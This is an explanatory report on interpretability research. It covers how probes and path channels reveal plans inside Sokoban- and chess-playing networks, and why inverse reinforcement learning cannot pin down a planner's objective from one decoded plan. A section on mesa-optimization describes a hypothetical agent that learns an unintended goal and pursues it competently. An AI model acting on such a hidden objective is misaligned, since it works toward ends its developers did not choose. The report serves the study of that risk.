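# Why finding a plan inside a neural network does not reveal the planner's objective

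## Planners, plans, rewards and objectives

Some neural networks that learn to play games plan several moves ahead, and researchers can now read those moves from a network's internal activity before the network makes them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a marked target. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a network's activations. One probe predicts, for every square of the board, whether the player will push a box off that square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later read similar routes directly from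 single channels of a Sokoban network's memory, without using probes.

Suppose that one such chain of arrows runs from a box, two squares to the right, to a target. The same arrows would appear under at least three different criteria. The obvious one is getting boxes onto targets. Another is finishing the level, with boxes on targets only a means to that end. A third is leaving no target square uncovered, whatever covers it. Working out why the box is going to the target therefore takes an inference beyond the arrows themselves, and describing that inference requires some vocabulary.

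### Sokoban and its training reward

Most of this research uses a version of the game with a playable area of eight squares by eight, four boxes and four targets. At each step the player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is on the far side, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. A level ends when all four boxes are on targets or when the time limit of about 120 steps runs out.

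Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A player who chooses each push without looking ahead will eventually make such a mistake, which is largely why researchers use the game to study planning.

The networks learn the game by reinforcement learning. They play, receive a numerical reward after every step, and training adjusts them to increase the total. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber et al., 2017) lists the rewards and gives a reason for each.

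| Event | Reward | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | −0.1 | Encourages the agent to finish sooner |
| The player pushes a box onto a target | +1 | Encourages pushes onto targets |
| The player pushes a box off a target | −1 | Stops the agent from collecting the +1 repeatedly with one box |
| All boxes are on targets | +10 | Strongly rewards solving the level |

Random moves almost never solve a level, so a reward given only for solving it would leave an untrained agent with almost nothing to learn from. The designers added the smaller reward terms to get learning started, and they note that solving the level is always optimal under the full reward. So even the training reward combines the outcome the designers wanted, solved levels, with terms added to help the agent learn.

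The published penalty per step varies. Racanière and colleagues give −0.1, as do the papers by Taufeeque's group. Guez, Mirza and colleagues give −0.01 in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), although they state that they follow the 2017 scheme. Bush and colleagues also give −0.01. One of these figures may be a mistake. Comparing a network's objective with its training reward requires knowing which value was used to train that particular network. This report uses −0.1 throughout.

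### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning describes a task like this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines this model using the first five items below. The other three describe how an agent behaves within it.

| Term | Meaning | Example in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
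| State, s | Everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next | The positions of the walls, targets, boxes and player |
| Action, a | A choice open to the agent | Move right |
| Transition dynamics, p(s′ given s, a) | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | Moving right into a box with a free square behind it shifts player and box one square, with probability 1 |
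| Reward function, r(s, a) | A score for a state, an action or a transition | A push that puts the first box on a target earns −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 |
| Discount factor, γ | A number, usually just below 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | With γ = 0.97, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as about 7.4 |
| Policy, π | A rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each state | In this position, move right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1 |
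| State value, V(s) | The expected discounted sum of future reward from s | 10.06, three pushes from the end of a level |
| Action value, Q(s, a) | The same sum when the agent takes action a first | 9.66, if the agent first wastes a step there |

The last two figures come from a position with one box still to place, three pushes from its target. The first two pushes earn −0.1 each. The third earns the step cost, the bonus for the box and the prize for the level, or 10.9 in all. With a discount factor of 0.97, the value that the Sokoban researchers use, the sum is

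V(s) = −0.1 + 0.97 × (−0.1) + 0.97² × 10.9 ≈ 10.06.

If the player walks into a wall first, it pays 0.1 and faces the same position one step later, so

Q(s, wall) = −0.1 + 0.97 × 10.06 ≈ 9.66.

The second calculation applies the general rule that Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q follows an optimal policy. Both calculations assume perfect play afterwards. Value always depends on the policy being followed, so a clumsier player in the same position would have a lower value.

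The step cost accounts for 0.1 of the gap between 10.06 and 9.66, and discounting accounts for the other 0.3. An agent that maximized the discounted sum of rewards would therefore prefer the short route even if the step cost were zero, so a plan that takes the short route is weak evidence that the planner's objective includes a step cost.

### The network

Most of the work on decoded plans in Sokoban studies the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that carries a memory from one step to the next, laid out as a grid that matches the board. The usual version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times, called ticks, for each move. The network therefore performs nine layers of computation in sequence before it acts. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a board-sized grid of numbers,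 so a researcher can look up what the network holds about a particular square.

After the last tick, the result passes through a shared layer of 256 units that feeds two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move. The value head, or critic, gives a single number that estimates V for the policy the network currently follows. During training, when a game turns out better than the critic estimated, the update makes the moves that led there more likely, and when it turns out worse, the update makes them less likely. After training, the policy head alone picks the moves, though the critic still produces its estimate.

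Guez and colleagues gave the network neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure, which is what "model-free" means in these papers' titles. Their DRC(3,3) nevertheless solved 99% of test levels from the standard set. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3). It has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards and small enough to examine channel by channel. If such a network plans, as probes and interventions indicate, it learned to because planning earned reward.

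### Three things called "the objective"

People who ask what a trained network is optimizing may mean any of three things, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named separately in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

One is the criterion used to train the network, which they call the base objective. For the Sokoban networks, this is the discounted sum of the rewards in the first table. The researchers wrote it down, so nobody has to infer it. From here on, this report calls it the *training reward*.

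Another is the criterion that the trained network itself uses to rank plans, if it uses one. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the learned optimizer sits one level below the training process that produced it.) They define an optimizer by its internal workings, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. From here on, *objective* without qualification means this internal criterion.

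The last is the *behavioural objective*, which the network appears to pursue, judging by what it does. Almost anything has one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but describing it this way gives no information about bottle caps.

A network's objective can differ from its training reward because training scores only what the network does on the training levels, not the criterion behind its moves. Any criterion that produces good enough moves on those levels can survive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so the reward gives no basis for selecting the first over the second. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for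 the red objects. This matters for safety because a network with the wrong objective would still plan well, but for something nobody asked for.

It is not settled whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Taufeeque and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that it is, and identify the activations that carry the plan as a kind of learned value function. They also report a harmless mismatch with the training reward: these activations do not reflect the length of a plan, while the training reward includes a penalty for every step. In a 2024 paper, the same group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The 2025 paper explains the mechanism in much more detail. But a mesa-optimizer's search is, by definition, guided by an objective that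 the network explicitly represents. It is debatable whether activations that make one route win out over another amount to that, so the qualifier "if it uses one" is still needed.

In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same researchers (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) say they ultimately want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its "true goal" is. These are separate questions, and a decoded plan bears far more directly on the first than on the second.

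### Working backwards from behaviour

Researchers have already studied how to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines this problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) explains that *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is named for reversing reinforcement learning, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour.

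Economists have worked on nearly the same problem under another name, and one of their studies shows why a reward function is useful even when the behaviour is already visible. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that the economists could not use past sales to predict the effect of lowering it. They therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to calculate how owners would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Similarly, a plan decoded from a network covers only one level, but the network's objective, if researchers could establish it, would help them predict what the network will do in situations where it has not been tested.

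More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, and only partially identifiable if a set of reward functions would remain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes this precise by treating a data source as a function from reward functions to data. If two reward functions yield the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart from that data. Collecting more of it doesn't help, although it would reduce ordinary statistical uncertainty. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to ten, measuring the sum more accurately won't tell you what they are. In inverse reinforcement learning, the extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and so fits whatever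 the agent does.

A decoded plan provides much the same kind of data as the network's behavior. Apart from any draft plans the network abandons along the way, a perfect decoder would show a researcher what they could have learned by watching the network play the level to the end, only sooner. This helps researchers predict the network's actions and catch a bad move in time, but it adds little evidence about the network's objective.

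A decoded plan shows what a network is about to do, but many different objectives would rank that plan first. Inferring the objective from the plan is therefore inverse reinforcement learning, and a researcher can narrow the candidates only with further evidence or explicit assumptions.

The researcher first shows that the network has a plan and acts on it, then lists the objectives that would produce that plan. Next, the researcher has to separate the objective from the planner's habits and from its beliefs about the game. Changing the environment or intervening on the plan itself can rule out some candidates. The network's value estimates, read separately from its policy, provide further evidence. Finally, the researcher decides which of the remaining ambiguities matter for the purpose at hand and reports the result in those terms.

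## Finding a plan inside a network, and what that proves

The first evidence that the DRC plans came from its behaviour. It solves difficult levels, and more of them if researchers make the player stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra computation. Mechanisms other than planning might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the network. By their definition, a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it chooses its moves. They therefore looked for a representation of future moves, watched it develop, and then edited it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

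### Choosing what to look for

Researchers must decide in advance what property a probe will predict, so they need a guess about how a plan would look inside the network. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, and the DRC's memory is a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two properties of a square, which they call concepts:

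- *Agent approach direction*: whether the player will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction.
- *Box push direction*: whether the player will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction.

Each property takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. These values can't be read off the board, so the researchers let the agent play each level to the end, then labelled every earlier position with what the agent went on to do. If the agent later pushes a box two squares to the right onto its target, the box's starting square and the square to its right get the label "right". The target gets "never", provided no other box passes through.

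They also tested whether the network instead stores a timed list of actions, such as left, left, up, right, by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a layer's entire memory and had 10,240 parameters each, yet they did only modestly better than probes that read the raw board. The DRC's plan is therefore closer to a map with arrows than to a list of instructions. The arrows show where the boxes will go, but usually not which box the player will move first.

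### Training and testing the probes

Each probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations it reads by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each of the five values. A "1x1" probe reads only the 32 activations that one layer holds at one square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. This small size matters because a large, flexible classifier might compute the agent's route itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

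Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of play (about 107,000 positions) and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. As a baseline, they trained probes of the same design on the raw board.

They scored the probes by macro F1. For each of the five values, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five values, and a perfect probe scores 1. Ordinary accuracy would mislead here. On most squares the correct label is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right while finding no plan at all. Averaging the published scores for the five values gives these results:

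| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the network's memory (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 |
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3x3 patch of the network's memory (layers 1, 2, 3) | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 |
| A 3x3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because it uses only what is on that square. The 3x3 baseline is a fairer comparison and scores about twice as high. The probes that read the network's memory gain much less from the wider view, so most of the information about a square's future is already stored at that square in the memory. The board determines what the agent will do, since the network computes the agent's actions from it. The comparison shows that the network has already done much of that computation and stored the result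 in a form that a probe with 160 weights can read.

### Watching a plan form

The researchers ran the probes on every square after every tick, so they could watch the arrows appear. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. The network later drops some routes. In one level, the arrows first mark the shortest route to a target, which takes a box down a corridor. Pushing the box that way would block the corridor, and the player could no longer get behind the box to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that works replaces those arrows.

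Such examples come from levels that the researchers built to make plans easy to see, and they call this evidence qualitative. In one of two larger tests, they held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks.

The other test used levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the near box onto its target first earns +1 immediately, but it blocks the corridor and loses the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent had to stand still for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps before moving when the corridors were 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long. This fits a search that works back from the far end a few squares at a time. If the agent has to move before the search reaches the entrance, it makes the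 losing push.

F1 measures how closely the arrows match what the agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues treat the rising F1 as a sign that the plan is getting better, but a network that planned carefully to push every box into a corner could show the same rise.

Evaluation is the condition in their definition most relevant to the objective, because a network needs some criterion to evaluate plans, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the clearest examples, the abandoned draft could not have worked, so a planner with almost any reason to get the box to that target would have dropped it. A choice between two workable routes would be more informative. The researchers came close to testing this when they removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route for one box. In their five published examples, the network switched to the new route three times and kept the old one twice.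 They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

The remaining condition is that the plan influences the agent's moves. Adding a probe's learned weights to the network's memory does change the agent's route (described in the section on intervening on the plan). The researchers also found both concepts in DRCs of other shapes and in a plain feedforward network with no memory between moves, so the result does not depend on one design.

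### From probes to path channels

A probe learns to use any information that helps it predict its label. For example, a channel that marks the positions of targets would help a probe predict where boxes are going, even if that channel held no part of any route. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, earlier Sokoban probes gave weight both to channels that carry the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it. One sign of this is that edits based on the probes redirected the agent less reliably than edits to the plan-carrying channels themselves. A probe can therefore decode a plan accurately and still mislead researchers about where the network stores it.

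Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected all 96 channels of their network's hidden state by hand. They classed 59 as path channels, of which 20 track the movement of boxes, 10 track the movement of the player, and 29 combine several directions. In a box channel for "right", a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will move right. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight carry only the next move, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

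Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later moves. The network can therefore plan to push one box right across a square soon and another down across the same square later. This means the plan includes some information about the order of moves, which a single set of arrows lacks.

Labels made by hand can reflect what the person hoped to see, so the researchers checked them by trying to reproduce each channel's activity from simple features of the game. Features of the current board alone gave correlations below 20% for every channel. When they added the future movements of the boxes and the player, the correlation rose to 66% for the box channels and 51% for the player channels. A simpler automatic labelling method gave matching results on four other networks they trained separately.

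They then tested whether the network depends on what these channels store. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and recomputed its activation from the previous observation alone. This erases what the channel had carried over from earlier steps but keeps whatever the network can recompute from that observation and the other channels.

| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate on medium-difficulty levels |
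|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels, since resetting 59 might do more damage than resetting 37 simply because there are more of them. With equal numbers, the path channels still matter about four times as much. Resetting the channels shows that the agent's success depends on the information in them, whereas a probe can show only that the information is present. But the experiment doesn't indicate what the plans are for, because any agent whose plans happen to solve levels would solve fewer levels without them, whatever objective it used to rank the plans.

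### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have found similar evidence in a much larger network that plays a harder game. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and proposes a move after a single pass over the board.

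The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not, each with one winning line of play. They replaced the network's activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered board, and measured how much this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct first move. The effect was large at the square where the third move would land, the third move being the player's next one after the opponent's reply. On average, it was enough to cut a probability of 50% to about 13%. The effect was much smaller at most other squares. A probe could also predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

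These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which two first moves are about equally good. Disrupting the later part of one line often made the network favour the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which were fainter for moves further ahead, but could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

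In the same network, a plan can also be present and active without deciding the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the winning move was the network's top choice at some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another move. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The third move was still decodable, with up to 79% accuracy against 90% in solved puzzles, and disrupting it still lowered the probability of the winning move.

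The winning move was usually a sacrifice or another forcing move, and the network tended to play a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues traced this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they altered the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its value head had favoured the winning move in 97.0% of them. In these positions, a researcher who found the plan and assumed its goal was the network's objective would predict the wrong move.

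### What a located plan establishes

The way researchers label the probe's training data limits what a decoded plan can reveal about the objective. In Sokoban, a square's label depends on the board, the game so far, and what the agent does next, but not on reward. If one researcher believed the network was optimizing for boxes on targets and another believed it was optimizing for finished levels, both would record the same games, attach the same labels, train the same probe, and get the same decoded plan. Path channels have the same limitation, because researchers identified them by matching activations to the later movements of boxes and the player. The network may also hold information about reward or value, but finding it takes a different measurement.

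When probes beat their baselines, the plan appears before the moves, and disrupting it changes play, a researcher may conclude that:

- the network represents its future moves, or their effects on the board;
- it forms this representation before it makes those moves;
- it uses the representation in choosing what to do, at least in the kinds of position tested.

The same evidence leaves open:

- whether the plan decides the move in any particular position, since other parts of the network may outweigh it;
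- whether the network ranks plans by a single criterion at all;
- if it does, what that criterion is.

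## Listing the objectives that fit one decoded plan

Suppose that a researcher has decoded a plan from a network and shown that the network uses it. The argument that this does not settle the network's objective has five steps:

1. A decoded plan shows, at best, the moves the network will make in one level, or their effects on the board.
2. An objective affects that plan only through the way it ranks the available plans.
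3. Many different objectives rank the same plan first.
4. All of those objectives lead to the same decoded plan, so the plan gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.
5. To choose among them, the researcher needs other evidence or an explicit assumption.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. It also assumes that the planner picks its top-ranked plan and understands the game. If the planner has odd habits or false beliefs, even more objectives could fit the plan. Step 1 can also be challenged, because a researcher who can read activations sees the plans a network abandons as well as the one it keeps.

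### Six objectives for one plan

In an example Sokoban position, three of the four boxes are already on targets along the left-hand wall, where the player cannot get behind them to push them right. The last box's target is three squares to its right, against the right-hand wall, and the player stands directly to the left of the box. The decoded plan is to push right three times.

Here are six rival objectives that fit the plan, each with the value of the plan at a discount factor of 0.97 and the value of wasting one step before carrying it out.

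| Objective | What earns reward | Plan | Plan after a wasted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | As in the published scheme | 10.06 | 9.66 |
| Training reward without the step cost | Box bonuses and the prize for solving | 10.35 | 10.04 |
| Training reward, doubled | The same events, at twice the amounts | 20.12 | 19.31 |
| Boxes against the right wall | 1 for each box pushed against that wall | 0.94 | 0.91 |
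| End the episode | 1 when the level ends, for whatever reason | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Nothing | 0 always | 0 | 0 |

The first five objectives all rank the plan above every alternative, but not all of them would give the same rankings in other levels. Doubling the reward doubles the value of every plan in every level, so a planner that always takes the best plan would never behave differently. Removing the step cost would rarely change its behaviour, because discounting already favours short routes. The right-wall objective fits only because the target happens to be there, and an agent with that objective would fail most other levels. An agent whose objective is to end the episode solves levels because that is the quickest way to end it. In a level it could not solve, it would gain nothing by putting boxes on targets, whereas the training reward still gives 1 for each.

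Under the zero reward, all plans are equally good, so pushing right three times is optimal and so is walking in circles. Whether this objective fits depends on how the planner breaks ties. If it chose at random, a straight run to the target would be very unlikely, so the researcher could set the zero reward aside. If it always broke ties by pushing boxes to the right, the straight run would be expected even under the zero reward.

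The list of objectives that fit the plan is also infinite. If a plan ranks first under two objectives with the same discount factor, it also ranks first under any positively weighted sum of them, because any plan's value under that sum is the same weighted sum of its values under the two objectives. For example, half the training reward plus three times the right-wall reward also fits.

### A chain of three states

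A second level would expose the right-wall objective. Other rival objectives are much harder to expose, and we can see why in a game small enough to solve by hand.

The game has two ordinary states, s0 and s1, and a goal state that ends the game. In each ordinary state the agent can "stay" or "go", which moves it one state forward. The discount factor is 0.9. Going from s1 to the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The best plan from s0 is "go, go", which has a total discounted reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

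Now change the reward by *potential shaping*. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with 0 for the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Let Φ(s1) = 5 and Φ(s0) = 0. The new rewards are:

- "go" at s0: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- "stay" at s0: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0
- "go" at s1: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4
- "stay" at s1: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5

The table compares the original reward with this shaped twin, and with a third version that adds 1 to every step before the goal.

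| | Original | Shaped twin | 1 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" at s0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| "Stay" at s0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Go" at s1 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| "Stay" at s1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Value of "go, go" from s0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Value of staying at s0 for ever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under the shaped twin, "go, go" is still the best plan and is still worth 0.9, since 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. But reaching the goal now gives the agent a reward of −4. It goes there because the alternatives are worse: staying at s1 forever gives −5 in total, and staying one step before leaving gives −4.1. Someone who saw only the original rewards would explain the plan by saying that the agent wants to reach the goal, while someone who saw only the twin's rewards would explain the same plan by saying that it wants to reach s1 and then leaves with the smallest available loss.

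Shaping works for any potential because the added terms cancel. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same potential, with the same discount weight, when it leaves. Over a whole plan, only −Φ(start) remains. This is the same for every plan from that starting point, so shaping doesn't change their order.

Adding 1 to the reward for every step makes avoiding the goal forever the best plan. "Go, go" earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while an agent that never finishes earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

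This result depends on the game ending at the goal. If the agent stayed at the goal and kept collecting 1 per step, every plan would gain exactly 10, and "go, go" would win by 10.9 to 10. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that act forever, for which adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy. In a game that ends, a positive constant makes each extra step worth having, so it can change the policy if it is large enough. Adding only 0.1 per step still leaves "go, go" ahead, by 1.09 to 1.

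Sokoban levels end when the last box reaches its target. The last push is worth 11 before the step cost, and delaying it by one step loses 3% of that, or 0.33. If the network's objective included a bonus for each step instead of a cost, delaying the last push would be worthwhile only if the bonus were above about 0.34. The three-push plan is therefore compatible with a step cost, no step reward or a small step bonus.

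The bonuses for individual boxes are also close to potential shaping. If the potential Φ is the number of boxes on targets and there is no discounting, the shaping term is +1 when the player pushes a box onto a target and −1 when the player pushes one off, as in the training reward. The match is not exact. True shaping would subtract points on the final push, because the potential must be 0 once the level ends, and with discounting it would also subtract 0.03 per step for each box resting on a target. But without discounting, every route that solves a given level earns the same total in box bonuses, whatever order it places the boxes in. A plan that solves a level is therefore weak evidence about whether the planner's objective rewards individual boxes or only the finished level.

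### What the theorems establish

Researchers have proved general versions of these examples. How much the agent's behaviour reveals about its objective depends on what each result assumes about the agent.

The oldest result in the field covers an agent that always acts optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action a that the policy does not choose:

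(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P* is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy's action, and Pₐ is the same table under the alternative. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the agent follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that no alternative leads, on average, to more valuable next states than the policy's own action.

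Setting R to zero satisfies every inequality, whatever the policy. So does any constant R, since all states then have the same value. These *degenerate* solutions fit any behaviour, so they don't explain it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the remedy, which is to pick the reward that makes the policy's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours few non-zero ones. This gives a usable answer, but the margin, the cap and the penalty express the researcher's view of what a reward function should look like, and two researchers with different views would get different answers from the same behaviour.

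As Cao and colleagues restate the result, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping a reward, by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process with the same discount factor, whatever its transition dynamics. In a particular game, many rewards that shaping does not produce also fit the plan. In the three-state chain, for example, "go, go" remains the only best plan as long as the reward for "stay" is below 0.09 at s0 and below 0.1 at s1, so the agent might strongly dislike waiting or slightly enjoy it.

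An agent that sometimes takes second-best actions reveals more, because the frequency of its lapses shows how much worse it considers them. The Sokoban network's policy head gives a probability for every move, so a researcher might hope to exploit this. Cao and colleagues analyze the standard model of such an agent, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Their theorem says that for any policy of this kind, and for *any* function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

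f(s, a) = λ log π(a given s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The policy fixes the first term but does not fix the rest, which is potential shaping with the sign of Φ reversed. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k values, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n values undetermined, one per state. The chain has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so the potentials of s0 and s1 are undetermined.

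If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is λ times the log of the probability with which the agent already takes it. This reward restates the agent's behavior as an objective, much as one could say that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes being a bottle cap. Such a reward exists for every policy that gives each action some probability.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping leaves such a policy unchanged, and credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that no other change to the reward does. Kang explains that behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of their appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. In the original chain, going from s0 is attractive only because of what comes next, whereas in the twin it gives an immediate reward of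 4.5 but leads to a bad state.

Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the modeller fixes the payoff of replacement and estimates the rest. If a researcher fixed the reward for "stay" at 0 in the chain, only the original reward would remain, because the twin gives −0.5 for staying at s1. But Kang calls this a normalization. For any reward function, some choice of potential brings the fixed action's reward to 0, so this method selects one member from each family of twins without showing that it is the agent's own reward. When a paper reports a unique recovered reward, it may be unique because of such a convention.

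The first of these theorems covered games with finitely many states and actions, such as Sokoban. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results on reward identifiability to infinite and continuous sets of states and actions, so the problem is not limited to small games.

### From a full policy to a single plan

All of these results assume that the researcher knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. One decoded plan gives far less information. Treating each as a function from reward functions to data, as before, makes them easier to compare. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this scheme to sort reward functions into groups that yield identical data, and call the sorting an *invariance partition*.

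The first four rows below apply their theorems to a deterministic game such as Sokoban. The last row follows from a rule they also prove.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) for every state and action | Changes to transitions that cannot happen |
| Action probabilities in every state, from a planner with a known level of noise | The above, and potential shaping |
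| All the optimal actions in every state | The above, and any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| All the optimal actions, but only in the states an optimal agent visits | The above, and almost any change in states it does not visit |
| One plan from one starting position | The above, and any change that keeps this plan among the best |

The chain shows the difference between the second and third rows. Suppose the planner follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value. With β = 10, the agent goes with probability 0.71 at s0 and 0.73 at s1, under both the original reward and its shaped version. Doubling the original reward would raise the probability at s1 to 0.88, so a reward and its double produce different action probabilities, although they produce the same best plan. But a planner with the doubled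 reward and β = 5 would again give 0.73. The researcher therefore has to know how noisy the planner is to infer the reward's scale from the probabilities.

The phrase "all the optimal actions" in the third row also assumes that an agent facing several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the agent breaks ties by some other rule, its policy does not reveal which other policies would have been optimal. And in all but the most trivial games, a researcher who knows all the optimal actions still cannot tell how the planner ranks the remaining policies.

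The last row follows from the rule that nothing computed from a set of data can distinguish more reward functions than the data itself. One can compute a plan from a policy by starting in one position, following the policy and writing down the moves, so two reward functions that lead to the same policy also lead to the same plan. But reward functions that lead to the same plan can lead to different policies. In the position with six rivals, the training reward and the right-wall reward lead to the same plan, but they recommend different moves in levels whose targets are elsewhere. One plan is therefore less informative than a full policy. A map of box arrows is less informative still, since it usually leaves out which box the player moves first.

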